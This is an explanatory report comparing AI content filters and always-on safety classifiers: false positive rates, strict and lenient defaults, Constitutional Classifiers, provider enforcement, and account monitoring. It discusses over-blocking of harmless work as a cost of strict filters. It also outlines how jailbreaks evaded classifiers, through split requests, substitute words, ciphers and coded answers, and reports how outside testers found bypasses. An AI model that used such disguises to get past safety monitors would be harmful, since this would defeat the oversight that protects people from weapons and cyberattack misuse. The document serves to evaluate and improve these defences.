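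According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1% in practice. Platforms 1 and 2 met that standard even at their strictest settings, but some newer classifiers don't. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a new open filter blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text prompts from real traffic.

The base rate of harm is usually even lower for answers than for prompts, because the model refuses many harmful requests. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people labeled prompts and answers for several categories of harm, and 17.1% of the prompt labels were harmful, compared with 2.9% of the answer labels. An automatic grader wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless answer labels, but just 23% of its flags were correct, and it missed about half of the harmful answer labels.

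### The case for lenient defaults

A strict default causes these false alarms for every customer who doesn't change it, including those whose users rarely ask for anything harmful. Customers notice blocked requests immediately, while a harmful request that gets through may never be noticed. This probably pushes providers towards lenient defaults, whether or not they are the right choice for the public.

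Customers also need different filter settings. Google gives the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may want to allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. Google says it leaves the adjustable filters off because the model's default behaviour covers most uses.

Unit 42's results give this argument some support. Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one. In the example above, switching from Platform 1 to Platform 2 catches 380 more harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones. The switch is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is at least 13 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

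But a missed request does little harm if the model refuses it. If the model gives a harmful answer to only 14 of every 123 missed requests, as in Unit 42's test, then a harmful answer has to be about 115 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the stricter filter. To justify going from Platform 2 to Platform 3, it has to be about 110,000 times as bad.

Strict filters can also hinder independent research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's classifiers interfered with outside tests of Claude Fable 5's capabilities. Scores measured with the classifiers running can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. Testing without them avoids this problem, but the scores then apply to a model that the public can't use.

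The base-rate argument is a much weaker defence of having no filter at all. At its strictest setting, Platform 1 blocked only 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts and stopped more than half of the jailbreaks. A provider could also have its filters annotate by default instead of blocking, but Google's "Off" setting doesn't annotate.

### The case for strict defaults

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It expected many false positives, but argued that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

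Anthropic also sees strictness as a defence against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company has its classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the classifier's boundary may then unlock only something in the margin, such as routine security work, and nothing dangerous. This reasoning is sound when a disguise lowers the classifier's score a little. It is less convincing when a request is written in a cipher that the classifier can't read, because a dangerous request could then get through despite the margin.

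Stricter filters also block some ordinary requests. Anthropic acknowledged that a cybersecurity classifier it introduced in June 2026 flagged harmless coding and debugging tasks more often. Unit 42 found the same kind of mistake on all three platforms. Anthropic had also warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

A strict default can be temporary. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. In its tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use biology (work that could be used for good or harm), but it gives no detection rates for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

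Providers can make false alarms less disruptive by passing the request to a less capable model, so that the user still gets an answer. They can also check flagged requests more carefully before blocking them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. One version sent about 10% of traffic to the second check. A later version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the system.

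That would be about 500 flags per million requests, far fewer than on Platform 2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these classifiers look only for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Unit 42 turned on filters for every kind of harm. But the same design could work for broader filters. A filter like Platform 3's, which flags 13% of harmless prompts, blocks far too much on its own but could be useful as the first check in such a system.

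## What do the classifiers that customers cannot switch off add?

Always-on classifiers can add strong protection against a few severe harms, mainly cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Always-on classifiers add much less protection against harassment, scams and other ordinary harmful content, because they mostly don't screen for it.

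The provider decides which subjects an always-on classifier covers and the threshold at which it triggers, and customers have to apply for exceptions. These classifiers can also be much stricter than a general content filter. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some of those sessions presumably involved misuse and others harmless requests.

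### Where Anthropic draws the line on cyberattacks

A company that wants to fix the flaws in its software has to find them first, and so does an attacker. Anthropic therefore trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request:

- Prohibited uses include writing malware, exfiltrating stolen data and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of these.
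- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and developing exploits, are part of many security professionals' work but are also useful to attackers. The classifiers should block these too.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction as a safety margin.
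- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers aren't meant to block these, but sometimes do.

These classifiers don't cover cheating in games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams that don't involve malware. So they cover an email that tricks someone into installing malware, but not one that persuades a pensioner to send gift cards. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects but doesn't specify which.

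High-risk dual uses are especially difficult because their legitimacy depends on who is asking and whether the target system's owner has agreed, and a prompt can't prove either. Providers therefore vet customers through programmes such as Anthropic's verification programmes and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its approvals apply only to a particular user or service, project, model and product. The same prompt could therefore get different results from two projects in one organisation.

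### What happens after a flag

#### OpenAI

OpenAI introduced its checks with GPT-5 and sorts requests by risk. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay a streamed response while it runs further checks. Streaming begins only if the response passes; otherwise the request stops and the user sees no text. This avoids the weakness of OpenAI's optional moderation scores, which arrive only when the answer is complete. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about the delay doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules.

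OpenAI also acts against accounts. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block a single end user instead. It says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a user blocked by mistake could stay blocked. It also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

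OpenAI can temporarily suspend access when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, and further requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. Customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers, get extra checks on individual requests. These checks can return the same error, sometimes partway through a streamed response. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently, but a pattern of misuse is presumably harder to investigate without stored conversations.

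Account suspensions complicate bypass tests. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful prompts and OpenAI suspends the account after the 120th. The last 80 prompts all return errors, so the tester might count them as detections and report a detection rate of at least 40%, even if the classifier recognised only a handful of prompts. A tester with zero data retention could get a different result from the same prompts. OpenAI's developer documentation doesn't give detection or false positive rates for these checks.

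#### Anthropic and Google

When one of Anthropic's classifiers cuts off a streamed answer, the caller may already have received the beginning. In a batch job of many requests submitted together, Anthropic marks a blocked request as "succeeded" even though its stop reason is "refusal", so a tester could easily count it as a bypass.

Anthropic warns that after a block, refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewrites the message that triggered it, or clears the conversation. A tester who sends many prompts in one conversation could therefore record one detection as several, so it's better to start a new conversation for each prompt.

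The developer can also set up a fallback to another Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's own applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. If a tester turns on this fallback, a harmful answer may come from a weaker model. That answer is still a failure of the service, but it doesn't show that the attacker has gained access to Fable's abilities.

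Testers learn less from Google's fixed protections. Google returns the code "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" or "SPII" when it blocks prohibited content or sensitive personal data, but it lists no such code for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence about always-on classifiers comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a method for training classifiers from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with acquiring restricted ones. The training works as follows:

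1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that cover the rules, both harmful and harmless.
2. The researchers create variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak methods, often in combination.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak methods and invents new attacks.
4. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless text.

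The second and third steps address a weakness of ordinary moderation classifiers, which see few disguised prompts in training.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier updates its verdict after every token, which is a word or part of a word. After k tokens, it estimates

p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given what the model has written so far. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the answer stops there. The input classifier also learns to block prompts that ask the model to reply in a code, because the output classifier might not understand the reply.

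The researchers tested two versions. The first was a prototype, and they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, some participants had extracted harmful information, but nobody had got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, so it wouldn't have been practical to deploy.

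One participant seemed to have succeeded, but this was because Anthropic had misconfigured the service. The output classifier flagged the answer, but the service could deliver up to 128 more tokens after a flag, so the harmful text still reached the participant.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and was more practical. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the model alone refused 14% of attempts, while the model with classifiers refused over 95%. This matches Anthropic's later figures, in which 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Out of 100 attempts, the model would stop about 14, the classifiers would stop another 82, and four or five would succeed.

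The classifiers raised the refusal rate on traffic from Anthropic's chat application by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the system.

The 4.4% isn't directly comparable with the 41% of encrypted requests that passed OpenAI's moderation service in Xin and colleagues' test. The 41% includes requests that the model refused, and OpenAI's service covers a much wider range of subjects. Anthropic also chose the jailbreaks for its own test.

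### The second generation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, both involving disguise. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. They could also get the model to answer in substitute words or metaphors, which the output classifier could not recognize as harmful without the prompt that explained them.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed both problems with an "exchange classifier", which processes the answer together with the prompt. It is more likely to detect a split request once the model begins to reassemble it, and it can match substitute words to their definitions in the prompt. The first version used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. The researchers then reduced the compute needed with two-stage screening.

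The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing its answer. If a is the list of these internal values, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, earlier research found that a probe followed by a language model can get most of the language model's performance for little more than the cost of the probe.

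A probe may be particularly useful against disguised requests because it draws on the guarded model's processing and could detect the harm once that model has decoded the request. However, a probe can also react to superficial features of a disguise, as Zhang and colleagues found with Llama Guard.

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation required. This is consistent with the other published figures, since increasing 23.7% by half and then dividing by 40, the reported reduction factor, gives about 0.9%.

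The table shows the results of human testing. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer is useful if it is at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
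| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rates suggest steady improvement, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the older pair, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments for the two-stage system, and the classifiers protected different Claude models.

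These rates are also weak evidence of how often an attack works once someone has found it. A vulnerability could take thousands of attempts to discover and then work repeatedly until Anthropic fixes it, so 0.5 per 100,000 isn't the share of harmful prompts that get through.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Participants hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, if a jailbreak has to produce answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But expert testers outside the bounty programme did find one for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result for the final system is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak.

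Disguise can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% and 32.3% when the researchers used two jailbreaks that split up the questions and disguised the answers. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may receive unreliable instructions. The two jailbreaks lowered accuracy by very different amounts, though, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that lower it less.

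### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reported that the institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the approach to harmful tool calls over several steps, but it didn't get the model to complete a long malicious task. The institute said the results were interim and came from a compressed testing period, and it warned against judging how robust the safeguards were by how long the jailbreaks took.

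Timm and colleagues, by contrast, found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. They used ready-made jailbreaks, while the institute's testers developed theirs against this system, so the two results are compatible. Fable 5's safeguards therefore seem much better at stopping reused attacks than at stopping skilled people with time to experiment.

Researchers at Amazon found another bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality, and restored access on July 1.

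Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well the classifier will block new techniques. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from their tests.

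After the Amazon report, Anthropic drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from "informational" to "critical". The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. Critical is a high bar, though, and testers may have found jailbreaks at lower levels. The company also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

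### Monitoring accounts over time

A provider can also look for misuse across many requests from the same account, after the model has answered. This can work even when the classifier misses most of the requests. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 10% of a user's disguised prompts, and the provider reviews any account with three flags. If the flags are independent, a user who sends 100 such prompts has a 99.8% chance of being reviewed, even though the classifier misses about 90 of them.

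The same rule can also catch innocent people. A user who sends 1,000 harmless requests to a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% has about an 8% chance of getting three flags, which is a good reason to have a person review the account before suspending it. The rule also won't expose a disguise that never triggers the classifier, however many requests use it, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

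*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that Anthropic monitors conversations. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

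On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. Because the comparison is with another classifier, a disguised request that both missed wouldn't count as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking at this scale, but it can work for ranking conversations for review. Anthropic says that since June the technique has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

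Self-assessment may have an advantage with obfuscated prompts, because the model that decodes the request also assesses it. But a jailbreak that influences Claude's answer might also influence its assessment.

This kind of monitoring usually requires stored conversations, so Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default. For customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data, it is developing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in their own infrastructure.

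#### Keeping up with new jailbreaks

A classifier can become less effective as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

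Retraining the detector every week largely solved the problem. The detector labelled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers added them to its training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the unchanged version. Human labels gave no measurable further improvement.

This works when jailbreaks change gradually, so that the detector can recognise each new variant from its resemblance to earlier ones. If an entirely new disguise appears, the detector may label it harmless and then learn from its own mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, called active monitoring, which tests whether a suspicious prompt works as a jailbreak:

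1. A moderation classifier looks for harmful answers.
2. When it finds one, a language model separates the prompt's jailbreak wording from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the jailbreak wording with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the wording as a jailbreak.

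Active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of about 1%, making it less accurate overall than the retrained detector, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector missed. Because it depends on the first step, a jailbreak that makes the model answer in code could escape it.

The low miss rates probably overstate how well these methods would work against determined attackers. The data includes only reusable, single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. About 3,000 of the prompts combine just 76 jailbreak templates with different harmful requests, so the detector saw many templates repeatedly.

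### How much of this applies to ordinary harmful content?

The techniques should carry over to general content filters better than the results. Checking the prompt and answer together and training on disguised examples could both improve such a filter. But hate and harassment are harder to filter in some respects. Few people need instructions for producing a nerve agent, whereas an insult could come from a bully, a novelist or a victim describing what happened, so a filter with a wide safety margin would block a lot of ordinary conversation.

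The accuracy a model loses when a prompt is disguised also matters less for everyday harms. A small mistake can ruin a chemical synthesis, but a threatening message is still threatening if one sentence is clumsy. Attackers who want such messages can therefore use disguises that would be impractical for weapons research.

For these subjects, much depends on the model's training, which doesn't necessarily improve when classifiers for severe harms get stronger. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat application improved the results, but API developers have to write their own.

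Self-assessment may be the most relevant always-on check for ordinary harm, because it looks for any request that may violate Anthropic's usage policy. If someone used a disguised prompt to get messages for bullying a classmate, this check could flag the conversation and help Anthropic identify a repeat offender, but only after the user had received the messages.
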